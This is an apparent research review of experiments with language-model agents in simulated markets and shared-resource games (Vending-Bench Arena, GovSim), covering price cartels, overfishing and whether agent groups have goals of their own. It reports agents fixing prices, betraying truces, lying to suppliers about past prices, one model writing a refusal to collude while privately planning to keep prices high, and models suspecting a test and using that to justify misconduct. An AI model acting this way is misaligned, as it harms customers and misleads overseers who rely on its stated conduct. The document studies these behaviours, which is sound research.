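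In the July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents used human names and knew that their rivals were AI models, but not which model was behind each name. They could report problems to a management address, but the reply was always that management might or might not act, and it never did (Сизов, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, 2026).

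All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) summarises, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Сизов writes that Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report Sol, on the grounds that the move was competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

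Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while the GPT model, Sol, broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi.

In the next round, in September, Andon Labs ran four games between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and none of them colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. However, all three new models deceived their suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 took about 21% off the prices it had paid and told a new supplier that these were its old prices.

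The September agents finished with an average of about $8,850 each, compared with about $5,900 in July. This shows that agents can do well in the Arena without a cartel, but not that competing pays more than colluding, because the newer models may be better at running the business.

### Why the agreements broke

Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option, so each seller had a large incentive to break Sol's agreement. Suppose the three machines share customers equally at $2.15. For every three bottles sold, each seller sells one and makes a profit of 65 cents. A seller that drops its price to $2.14 sells all three and makes $1.92.

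The agreement made undercutting more profitable. If the others had been charging $1.60, a seller that undercut them by a cent would have made only 9 cents a bottle. Sol could gain by persuading its rivals to charge more even if it never intended to raise its own price. We can't tell from the price cut alone whether Sol planned this from the start or changed its mind once the others had agreed.

Matching Sol's price was also a weak punishment. If the street sold three bottles a day, Sol would gain an extra $1.27 on the day it undercut. Once the others matched it at $2.14, each seller would make 64 cents a day, only a cent less than under the agreement, so Sol would take 127 days to lose what it had gained. A price war at $1.60 would have cost it 55 cents a day, so three days would have been enough. The price war that Opus 4.8 threatened in May could have been this kind of punishment, unlike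 Opus 5's response to Sol.

The agents joined agreements when a higher price looked profitable and left when undercutting looked more profitable. We would expect this from agents told that only their own final balance counts, and loyalty to the cartel would not easily explain it. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard reached a similar view of motive in their own study of simulated vending businesses, in which they neither told agents to break rules nor forbade it. Soltes said in the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the agents' misconduct, which included colluding on prices, was a deliberate attempt to maximise profit.

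The Arena results are limited evidence about any one model. The June, July and September rounds had five, six and four games, and each had a different line-up. A model that would accept any offer to join a cartel will not show this tendency if it receives no offers. Andon Labs could separate a model's tendencies from its rivals' by running old and new models against the same opponents.

The agents may also behave differently because they suspect a test. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often knew they were in a simulation, and that this sometimes helped them justify misconduct. In a solo run in November, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details of the benchmark's research paper, as 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were tricks. In the Arena, such suspicion could lead a model to collude because it believed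 nobody would be hurt, or to refuse because it expected to be caught.

### Agreements and parallel prices in law

The messages would matter a great deal in court because they record the kind of agreement among competitors that, according to Glad, recent pricing-software cases depend on. Parallel high prices without an agreement are hard to prosecute.

If three human shop owners had exchanged the July emails, a prosecutor would have had evidence of a proposed minimum price and two acceptances. Sol's price cut would be a poor defence, because U.S. law prohibits the agreement even if its members don't keep to it. When AI agents write the emails, it is less clear who made the agreement, since the owners might never have read them. In Glad's view, intent lies with the people who choose to rely on a pricing system, which would make it hard for owners to blame the software.

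An agent can also refuse to make an agreement and still keep its prices high. In one case reported by NeuronFeed, an AI news site, Fable 5 answered an invitation to join a cartel with "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices". In its private reasoning, it planned to match its competitors' higher prices anyway, because this would probably be most profitable for everyone. If its rivals did the same, customers could pay as much as they would under a cartel, and a prosecutor searching the emails would find a written refusal to collude.

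## Shared fisheries, pastures and rivers

Sellers who hold back from competing harm their customers, but fishermen who limit their catch help everyone who depends on the lake, including themselves. Each fisherman still has a reason to overfish, because he keeps all of any extra catch while everyone shares the loss of stock. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin called the result the tragedy of the commons. Elinor Ostrom later showed that many communities avoid it by making their own rules and monitoring each other. Several groups of researchers have now run simulations in which language models act as the fishermen.

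### The lake, the pasture and the river

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation that most of this research uses. Five agents, all running the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, the agents privately and simultaneously decide how much to catch. They then see what each of them took and can discuss it freely. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below five tons, it collapses and the run ends. Otherwise, the run ends after 12 months.

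The instructions explain these rules and are designed to encourage neither cooperation nor greed. Each agent keeps a memory of earlier months, so it can recall who overfished and what the group agreed.

GovSim has two other settings with the same mathematics. In one, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, each sheep eats one hectare a month, and the remaining grass doubles. In the other, factory owners share a river, each pallet of goods pollutes 1% of the water, and the clean water doubles. An agent that can work out the right catch for the lake could use the same number for sheep or pallets.

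### How much the group can take

The sustainability threshold is the most the group can take in a month without shrinking the next month's stock. If the stock is h tons and the group takes x, the remainder doubles to 2(h − x) by the start of the next month, which is at least h as long as x is no more than h/2. A full lake holds 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons every month, or 10 for each agent.

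Suppose each agent takes 12 tons instead.

| Month | Stock at the start | Total catch | Tons left | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 (the agents want 60) | 0 | 0 |

The lake's fish stock collapses in the third month. *Kant-Q* (2026), which rebuilds the fishery for simple learning programs, explains that when there are too few fish to meet demand, GovSim hands them out one ton at a time, at random, among the agents that still want more. Each agent would get about 8 tons that month and 32 in total. At 10 tons a month, each would have caught 120 tons over 12 months.

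Even a selfish agent has good reason not to overfish if the others hold back. If four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 12, the lake starts the next month at 96 tons. The fifth agent must then take only 6 tons to bring the lake back to 100, so it gains 2 tons in the first month and loses 4 in the second. Overfishing therefore benefits only an agent with a discount factor below one half, the same threshold as for the two bakeries.

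If an agent expects the others to take whatever it leaves, its restraint would only benefit them, so it should take what it can now, no matter how patient it is.

### How researchers score a run

Piatti and colleagues use several measures. Survival time is the number of months before the resource collapses, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. Gain is the average number of tons per agent over the whole run. Equality is 100 if all agents catch the same amount and falls as their catches diverge. Over-use is the share of individual catches above the sustainable level.

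A gain of 120 counts as full marks, and a gain of 20 usually means that the agents emptied the lake in the first month. (Agents who knew that month 12 was the last could empty the lake then and reach 130.)

Each measure can mislead on its own. A group whose agents take only 5 tons each will survive, but it gives up half of the possible catch. Five agents that empty the lake in equal shares still score 100 for equality. Over-use is measured in catches, not tons, so a catch of 11 tons counts the same as one of 50.

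### Scores from 2024 and 2025

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three settings.

| Model | Survival rate | Survival time (months) | Gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight weaker models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

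GPT-4 had kept prices well above the competitive level in Fish and colleagues' market, but it sustained the shared resource in only one run of 15. The weaker models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, usually ruined it in the first month.

These scores are out of date, since all the models are several generations old. They are still useful because researchers have tested the same models under many variations, which helps explain why the models failed.

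Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. Each model retested succeeded or failed as it had in the original fishery. The fishery lasted 12 months in every run with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newly tested DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4-turbo caught the full 120 tons per agent and DeepSeek-V3 caught 119.4. GPT-4o never overfished, but it caught only 71.3 tons per agent, leaving much of the possible catch in the lake.

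The agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, emptied the lake in the first month by catching exactly 20 tons each. They had apparently divided the fish fairly, but had divided all 100 tons instead of the 50 that the lake could replace.

### Newer models

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) provides the best recent baseline. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, five times each. In this version, an agent needs 7 tons a month to stay in the game and can draw on savings when it catches less. When the lake was healthy and agents could talk freely, 72.5% of the 40 runs reached the end with at least one agent left, and 52.5% did so without anyone starving. Newer models therefore still fail quite often, even when the lake can easily feed everyone.

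In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 games of GovSim in each setting without discussion, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open-weights model. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning and then an action, the agents lasted an average of 5.6 months in the fishery, 2.6 in the pasture and 1.4 at the river.

A third experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four equal agents a shared pool of $120 that doubled each round, and did not let them talk. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B all sustained the pool for 12 rounds in every run. GPT-4o-mini did too, although it had emptied the lake in Curvo and colleagues' simulation in a month.

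The rules probably explain these results. In Borah's game, an agent earns a third of what it takes from the pool plus a quarter of what the group leaves there. It earns $1 by taking $3, only 25 cents more than it would earn that round by leaving the money there. In GovSim, an agent earns nothing that month from the fish it leaves in the lake. Borah also caps each agent's take at $30 per round. With less to gain from taking and a limit on the amount, even a weak model may hold back, so these results are poor evidence that language models have learned to manage a commons.

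### Greed

The simplest explanation of collapse is that agents are greedy. Piatti and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by letting four agents fish together for three months, then adding a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of only three runs in 15. The average gain fell more sharply, from 66.0 to 34.8 tons. In one run the newcomer started with a large catch but took less after the others objected. Greed evidently did damage, but the newcomer also had no history with the group, so part of the damage could have come from ignorance.

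In Borah's other experiments, one agent had more power than the other three and saw their choices before making its own. A "boss" could take up to $30, like everyone else, while a "king" could take everything that was left. In the last version, the king also told the others the size of the pool before they chose, and could lie. The table shows the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

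| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the eleven models that Borah tested, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The pool collapsed sooner when the powerful agent took a larger share of what remained.

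The kings' greed also reduced their own earnings. Llama-3.3-70B's five runs with a king gave identical figures, which imply that the three other agents took $15 each in the first round and the king took $60 of the remaining $75. The king earned $23.75. If it had taken $15 like the others, it would have earned $20, and the pool would have recovered fully. The king therefore gained $3.75 but lost the chance to earn about $20 in each of the next 11 rounds.

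A patient selfish king would have preserved the pool until the last round and then emptied it. In the surviving GPT-4o and o3 runs that Borah describes, the kings behaved much like this, taking little at first and a large share at the end. A selfish agent can therefore preserve a resource for a long time. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) likewise describes overuse by agents sharing an energy reserve as a self-defeating failure of coordination.

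### Failure to calculate the future stock

Piatti and colleagues favour a different explanation, that most models can't work out how their catches will affect the lake. They gave each model four sets of 150 short problems. One set asked for a sustainable catch when the agent was on its own, with no discussion. Scores on this set accounted for 92% of the differences in survival time between models, but even the best models chose a sustainable catch no more than 30% of the time. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't prove that arithmetic was the cause, because more capable models tend to be better at arithmetic, negotiation and following rules.

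A more direct test added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the stock would be smaller next month. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" On average, survival time rose by four months and each agent's gain by 29 tons. In Curvo and colleagues' reproduction, GPT-4o-mini went from one month to 12 and from 20 tons to the full 120. Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 also survived for the whole year.

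However, the sentence contains both a request to imagine everyone acting alike and the sustainable amount. GPT-4o-mini's agents may have switched from 20 tons to 10 simply because the sentence included the number 10. Giving one group of agents only the number and another only the moral framing would separate the two effects.

The idea of everyone acting alike can work, at least for simple learning programs, even when they aren't told how much to catch. *Kant-Q* trained programs in a copy of the fishery, using a rule based on this idea. They settled on 10 tons each and survived all 12 months.

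Yuan and colleagues found a mistake like GPT-4o-mini's in a 2026 model. Their own prompt told agents to work out first whether they were all drawing on the same resource, and then how to divide it. Without talking to each other, Qwen agents given this prompt survived an average of 10.2 months across the three settings. When the researchers removed the first step, average survival fell to 7.0 months. They attribute the drop to agents dividing up the whole stock instead of the harvest it could sustain.

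Borah's results are the best evidence that calculation is not the whole problem, because a model can evidently answer a question about the commons correctly and then fail to act on it. All six models that took Borah's reasoning tests were nearly perfect at predicting the next round's pool. They also chose correctly 92% to 96% of the time between taking the maximum now and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini got every question about sustainable amounts right, but with a king, its pool collapsed in the first round.

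### Failure to trust the others

An agent that knows the right catch may still overfish because it doubts that the others will hold back. Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, and over-use rose by 22%. When discussion was allowed, just over half of what the agents said was negotiation, and most conversations ended with a limit at or below the sustainable level.

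Besides building trust, discussion lets an agent that has worked out the limit tell the others. Curvo and colleagues observed this when they mixed DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini. In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent suggested 10 tons each, and a GPT-4o-mini agent that had taken 20 agreed to take 10 "if everyone else does the same". The table shows how the mixed groups did.

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Survival time (months) | Gain per agent |
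|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.0 | 119.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 23.6 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

GPT-4o-mini agents usually cut their catch after the others had spoken to them, but GovSim schedules the first harvest before the first discussion. If one agent takes 20 tons in that harvest and the other four take 10 each, the lake recovers to 80 tons, and catches of 8 tons each will keep it there. If two agents take 20, it recovers only to 60. The schedule therefore causes part of GovSim's high failure rate.

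Yuan and colleagues offer a purer version of the trust explanation, arguing that an agent that predicts a heavy harvest has a reason to harvest first. Their results give this mixed support. Average survival was 3.2 months under the standard prompt, which did not ask for predictions. Three prompts told agents to predict what other agents would do and respond to it. One of these reduced average survival to 2.0 months, but the other two raised it to 3.9 and 5.6. Whether prediction helps or hurts seems to depend on how the agent uses it.

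Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, manipulated trust directly by giving GovSim agents scores for their relationships with each other, with 1 the most positive and −1 the most negative. Depending on the run, the scores described how much the agents liked each other, how far they believed each other's statements, or how they responded to each other's proposals. The researchers also instructed the agents in the prompt to consider these relationships in all their decisions.

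Shen and colleagues combined the usual measures into one score out of 100 and tested four models in groups of three agents. Groups that fully trusted each other scored higher than groups that fully distrusted each other, by 80.7 points with GPT-4.1 and 36.5 points with Llama-3.3-70B. Groups with positive relationships clearly scored higher in ten of the 12 comparisons across models and types of relationship. The other two, both with Qwen-3-32B, were uncertain.

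Distrust can ruin a commons, but it didn't necessarily cause the collapses in groups that received no description of their relationships. Compared with that baseline, describing positive relationships to groups of five barely changed GPT-4.1's score, helped Llama-3.3-70B substantially in several versions, and had mixed effects on the other two models. If lack of trust were the main cause of collapse, telling agents to trust each other should have helped more consistently.

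### Laws and leaders

Under a binding rule, an agent no longer has to rely on the others' promises. Rehm let agents propose laws written as short computer programs, for example to cap catches, fine overfishing or move savings between members. The simulation tested each law, the agents voted on it, and any law that won a majority applied in every later month.

Rehm compared groups with and without this power in three environments. In the first, the lake could sustain a harvest of 50 tons, and the five agents needed 35 in total. In the second, the lake's capacity shrank, so that the total supply over the run only just met the agents' needs. In the third, the sustainable harvest fell to 28 tons, enough for four agents but not for five.

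| Environment | Survival without starvation, no laws | Survival without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain of 22.5 points under abundance is promising but uncertain. It is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.21). Laws helped in five of the eight models.

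Under fatal scarcity, the group could not feed everyone indefinitely even if it limited its fishing, so it needed outside supplies or fewer members. When Rehm started the common treasury with 100 units, survival without starvation rose to 27.5%, mostly because agents voted to share them. Letting the models reason for longer had the same effect on survival, but all 11 successful groups had removed members. Without these changes, agents often proposed to expel someone but almost always voted the proposal down if a preview of the law named the agent to be expelled. Greed for fish and poor arithmetic explain little of these failures.

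Elected leaders may help agents sustain a shared resource without binding laws. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a version of GovSim where regrowth varied randomly. Candidates presented plans and the other agents elected one of them, but each agent still chose its own catch. Elected leadership raised survival time by 128.6% and the group's total harvest-based welfare by 55.4%. The agents heard the winning plan before their first harvest, which removes the scheduling problem in the original GovSim. The researchers had also instructed some candidates to value the group's reward, and voters chose those candidates most often. The timing and the candidates' instructions may explain as much of the improvement as the election does.

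### The wording of the task and the goal

Agents do better with fish than with sheep or pallets, although the mathematics is the same, so they aren't reasoning only from the mathematics. Piatti and colleagues' models did best in the fishery, and Yuan and colleagues' Qwen agents lasted four times as long there as at the river. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it has only one quantity to track, while the other scenarios link two, such as sheep and grass. If so, the wording matters because it makes the calculation harder.

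Curvo and colleagues changed the scenario more drastically, placing the agents in a shared house where trash piled up. Each agent had to decide how much to remove, at some loss to itself. The game had the same structure as the fishery, but nearly every model that had ruined the lake now lasted the full 12 months or close to it. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B went from failing every run to surviving every run. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents were more anxious to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and note that some groups discussed taking turns, as people do with chores. Another possible explanation is that these models tend to name large numbers, which would empty the lake but keep the house clean.

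Translation had less effect. With Japanese instructions, DeepSeek-V3 still survived for 12 months and GPT-4o for 11, while GPT-4o-mini still failed in the first month. But DeepSeek-V3's gain fell from 119.4 tons to 85.8, so its agents fished more cautiously.

Shen and colleagues told some groups of agents that all their relationships were neutral. In 11 of 12 comparisons, these groups scored lower than groups whose prompt didn't mention relationships, even though the statement should have changed nothing. Perhaps the agents took "neutral" to mean that they owed each other nothing, or perhaps the extra text distracted them.

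None of these changes varies only the agents' goal. Rehm came closer with a series of votes on a fixed law that would remove one named member. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. That rose to 91% when the prompt included a note about their duty to the community, and fell to 2.5% when it included an instruction to act in their own interest. A comparable test of fishing would keep the lake and the rules the same and change only the goal, telling some agents to maximize their own catch this month, others their own catch over the year, and others the group's total.

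## Judging whether the group has an objective of its own

Two language-model sellers might both hold a price of $1.90 for at least five reasons. Each may be pursuing the long-run profit that its instructions ask for, and expect a price cut to start a price war. Each may be repeating advice from the business writing in its training data without checking whether it fits this market. They may not have found that a lower price would earn them more. If they run the same model, they may tend towards the same price without responding to each other. Or the pair may have an objective of its own, such as a high joint profit, that neither seller's instructions contain.

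Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the price record would look much the same under any of them. Asking the sellers wouldn't settle the question, because language models are unreliable at describing how they would behave in different situations, as Manning, Zhu and Horton found in work cited by Fish and colleagues. However, the explanations make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes something.

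| Explanation | Replace one seller | Tell sellers to ignore future profit | Wipe notes and history | Reword the instructions, keep the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own long-run profit | Prices recover if the newcomer is patient | Prices become competitive | Sellers have to find high prices again | Little change |
| Business advice from training | No change if the newcomer's training was similar | Little change | No change | Large change if the new words evoke different advice |
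| Missed undercut | Prices fall if the newcomer experiments more | No change | Prices return to opening guesses | Prices fall if the words encourage experiments |
| Same model, same leaning | No change with another copy, mismatched prices with a different model | Both sellers shift alike | No change | Both sellers shift alike |
| Group objective | The others bring the newcomer into line | High prices persist at the sellers' own expense | The others restore high prices if one seller forgets | Little change |

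### Taking away the incentive

Two sellers whose objective was their joint profit would keep prices high even if only today's profit counted. In Keppo and colleagues' simulations, patient DeepSeek sellers kept prices high, but pairs told to ignore the future priced competitively.

The patient pairs probably hadn't missed the profitable undercut either, since the same model lowered its prices to the competitive level when its instructions made undercutting worthwhile. A general belief that price wars are bad doesn't explain the high prices well, because it should have kept the impatient sellers' prices up too. The results for this model fit best with each agent pursuing its own firm's profit.

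Even if the sellers had a group objective and dropped it when their instructions conflicted with it, the instructions predict the price in both cases, so assuming the objective does not improve the prediction.

Other sellers fit other rows of the table. For Lee's Gemini sellers that stayed at $3.00 and hurt their own profits, a missed undercut is a much better explanation than any shared or private plan.

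### Habits that outlast their reward

Removing an incentive doesn't always remove the behaviour it produced. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents working on a series of joint tasks unrelated to markets. The reward favoured breaking a rule, and the agents could not satisfy both the reward and the rule. Pairs that never received a reward kept to the rule, but many rewarded pairs began to break it together. Cahyono saved 45 histories after the pairs had begun doing so, 15 for each of three models from different developers, and resumed each history several times with one thing changed.

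After Cahyono stopped the reward and notified the agents, most of the collusion continued. Pairs running OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna colluded in a little over half of the later rounds, and pairs running a DeepSeek or a Gemini model colluded in nearly all of them. When Cahyono also replaced one agent with a fresh copy of the same model, the pair stopped colluding, but only because the new agent followed the rule. The remaining agent still broke it in most of its decisions. Wiping both agents' memory ended the collusion in every history.

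These results indicate that the persistence comes from each agent's own record. The remaining colluder and the newcomer ran the same model under the same rule, but only the colluder had a record of earlier rounds and broke the rule. If the habit had belonged to the pair, we would expect the colluder to pass it on to the newcomer, but this never happened without a reward. In two of the three models, the newcomer instead influenced the colluder, which broke the rule less often than it had with its former partner.

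While the agents still received the reward, collusion often came back after one was replaced, even when the newcomer ran a different developer's model. In two of the three models, it came back faster than it arose between two fresh agents. A simpler explanation than the group recruiting a new member is that the newcomer learned from its own rewards, as any fresh agent would, and only one of the two agents still had to learn.

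The record also seems to have carried something narrower than an aim. In a side experiment, colluding GPT-6-Luna agents could have saved their partner from a penalty by lying, but none of their 60 answers was a lie. A pair committed to its joint reward would have had a reason to lie, although training towards honesty could also explain why they didn't. The same agents mostly followed a new rule when they could satisfy it. They apparently kept ignoring one particular rule because they had learned that they could.

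Still, a record can lead agents to continue a behavior after the reason for it has gone. In a small test with five histories, GPT-6-Luna agents' habit of colluding faded as the rewarded rounds dropped out of their memory, even though they could still see later rounds in which they had colluded without a reward. A pricing agent might likewise keep following a plan in its notes after the market conditions that justified it have changed.

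Nobody has shown this for pricing yet. Cahyono's agents kept full transcripts, whereas Fish and colleagues' sellers kept short notes and a limited price history. Cahyono also selected pairs that had started to collude fairly quickly, so the results may overstate how persistent such habits usually are.

*The Memory Curse in LLM Agents* provides further evidence that the record of past play affects what agents do. It tested seven models in four social dilemmas, games like the prisoner's dilemma, over 500 rounds. Giving agents a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Cooperation returned when the researchers replaced the history with an invented record of cooperation and kept the prompt the same length. Like implantation in the pricing experiments, this changed what agents did by changing what they read about the past, and it required no lasting aim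 in the agents or the group.

### Replacing a seller in a market

Cahyono also ran the replacement test on prices, using GPT-6-Luna in Fish and colleagues' two-seller market under prompt P1. Five markets ran for 30 periods. Cahyono counted a market as collusive once both prices were between about $1.70 and $2.31 in two periods, which happened in three of the five. Cahyono then continued each of these three for ten more periods in three versions.

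| Sellers in the last ten periods | Periods with both prices in the range, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Both original sellers | 30 |
| One original seller and one newcomer | 9 |
| Two newcomers | 1 |

Replacing a seller pushed prices out of the range at the top, because the newcomers opened near the price ceiling, well above the monopoly price. This made collusion look dependent on the sellers' shared history, although the replacement had raised prices instead of restoring competition. We would expect this of agents that start with a high guess and need time to improve on it, and ten periods is very little time. The range is also generous, since two sellers at $2.31 earn barely more than they would by competing. Cahyono did not consider the pilot a usable test, because fresh sellers had no competitive habit to return to.

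In a second pilot, five sellers in a double auction had all been asking the same price. After a memory wipe, they read the public record of trades and kept asking that price. No seller could gain by undercutting in that market, so matching was reasonable. But the pilot shows that a public record can preserve a price even when no seller remembers how it arose. To test whether agents' memory sustains a price, an experimenter has to reset the market record too.

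A related test is to add a participant. Garra found that an "active random entrant" lowered prices more than a warning or expected damages did. Under both P1 and P2, prices fell below the competitive level calculated for the market with the entrant. Sellers protecting their joint profit would not have let prices fall that far, but neither would sellers good at protecting their own.

### Changing the wording and the model

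Researchers have begun to work out what counts as evidence of a goal in a single agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigating a grid. The agent's behaviour changed with the difficulty of the task but stayed much the same when the researchers altered features irrelevant to the goal. Applied to a pair of sellers, this standard would require prices to respond to costs and demand. It would also require them to stay the same when the instructions change from P1 to P2 or from English to Portuguese, but they moved in both cases.

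That is evidence against a group objective, but it isn't decisive. The agent in the grid was also distracted by irrelevant objects that looked like goals, so an agent can have a real goal and still be somewhat sensitive to the wrong cues.

Sensitivity to wording fits the business-advice explanation best, since different phrases may lead a model to draw on different advice. The evidence for this explanation remains indirect. Fish and colleagues point out that tracing a model's output to particular training documents is still an open problem.

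The program around the model also matters. Bichler and colleagues report that their agents often recognised that high prices were profitable, but that some designs made it much harder to coordinate on them. Recognising a shared interest in high prices was therefore not enough to produce them.

A tendency shared by the agents probably contributes too. The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which successive generations of agents played a social dilemma and could inherit successful strategies. According to the report, groups of Claude agents cooperated 80% to 90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 groups started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. If we can predict how cooperative a group will be from the model its agents run, it is simpler to attribute the tendency to the model than to the group. But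 a shared model can't explain every high price, because sellers running different models also reached high prices in Lee's markets.

### High prices and empty lakes

A cartel and a sustainable fishery both depend on restraint. A seller in a cartel passes up customers it could win today, and a fisherman who preserves the lake passes up fish. Agents that took whatever they could would undercut each other and empty the lake, leaving low prices and no fish, while agents that held back for the good of the group would produce high prices and a healthy lake. A single drive to acquire resources therefore doesn't explain high prices and exhausted fisheries together.

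GPT-4 did neither. It priced high in the market but almost always ruined the shared resource in GovSim.

Differences in patience can't easily explain this, because a selfish agent that is patient and trusts the others would show restraint in both settings.

The settings differ more in what happens to a careless agent. Two sellers who both open with a high guess already look collusive, and they have 300 periods to improve. If five fishermen do the same, they can empty the lake in the first month, which ends the run. A habit of naming large numbers could therefore produce high prices in one experiment and collapse in the other, even if neither group had an objective of its own. Having sellers name a discount from a list price, so that a large number meant a low price, could test this.

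Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, cite the GovSim paper when they warn that competitive pressure may lead individually rational agents to exhaust a shared resource. This describes Hardin's tragedy well, but it fits the simulation less well because the GPT-4o-mini agents made a mistake even by selfish standards when they split the whole lake in the first month.

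### The case for describing the group

The idea of a group-level goal is coherent, as an example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows. In a common kind of learning system, an actor chooses actions that a critic scores highly, and the critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they behave like a single agent that does.

Jørgensen and colleagues would call a group an agent when we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They also require the group's behaviour to change with its circumstances. Without this requirement, any group could be described as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, since any behaviour is optimal for such an agent, and that description would predict nothing.

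This is a fair standard, and the group description of pricing agents could have met it, but so far that description has predicted badly. If the impatient DeepSeek pairs had been maximizing joint profit, they would have charged $1.92, but they charged $1.47. Fish and colleagues' market with unequal products also counts against the group description, though less strongly, because its sellers lacked the information to find the joint optimum.

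Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measures coordination directly. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all adjust in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they do better by taking different roles. One of Riedl's measures is

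S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's contribution, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. S is positive when the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do, added together.

Across 600 groups, S was typically above zero after corrections for chance. When Riedl gave the agents personas and asked them to think about what the others might do, they took on more distinct roles and the group's behaviour became more predictable. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into a collective. The evidence comes from pooling many groups, since only about 3.5% passed the test individually at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The more coordinated groups also didn't solve the puzzle significantly more often.

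Riedl's instructions gave every agent the group's target, so even if we accept the measurements, they don't show that the group had an aim nobody assigned. Rivals can also show this kind of coordination. If two bakers in a price war each open a cent below the lower of yesterday's two prices, you generally need both of those prices to predict today's. Riedl warns that such patterns arise in very simple systems and do not imply sophisticated cognition.

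Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) describe a harder case in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They paired 24 agents at random in each round and rewarded each pair for choosing the same letter from a list of ten. The agents remembered their last five encounters and did not know that they belonged to a population. With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Populations settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no preference on their first move, so the group seemed to have a preference that none of its members had.

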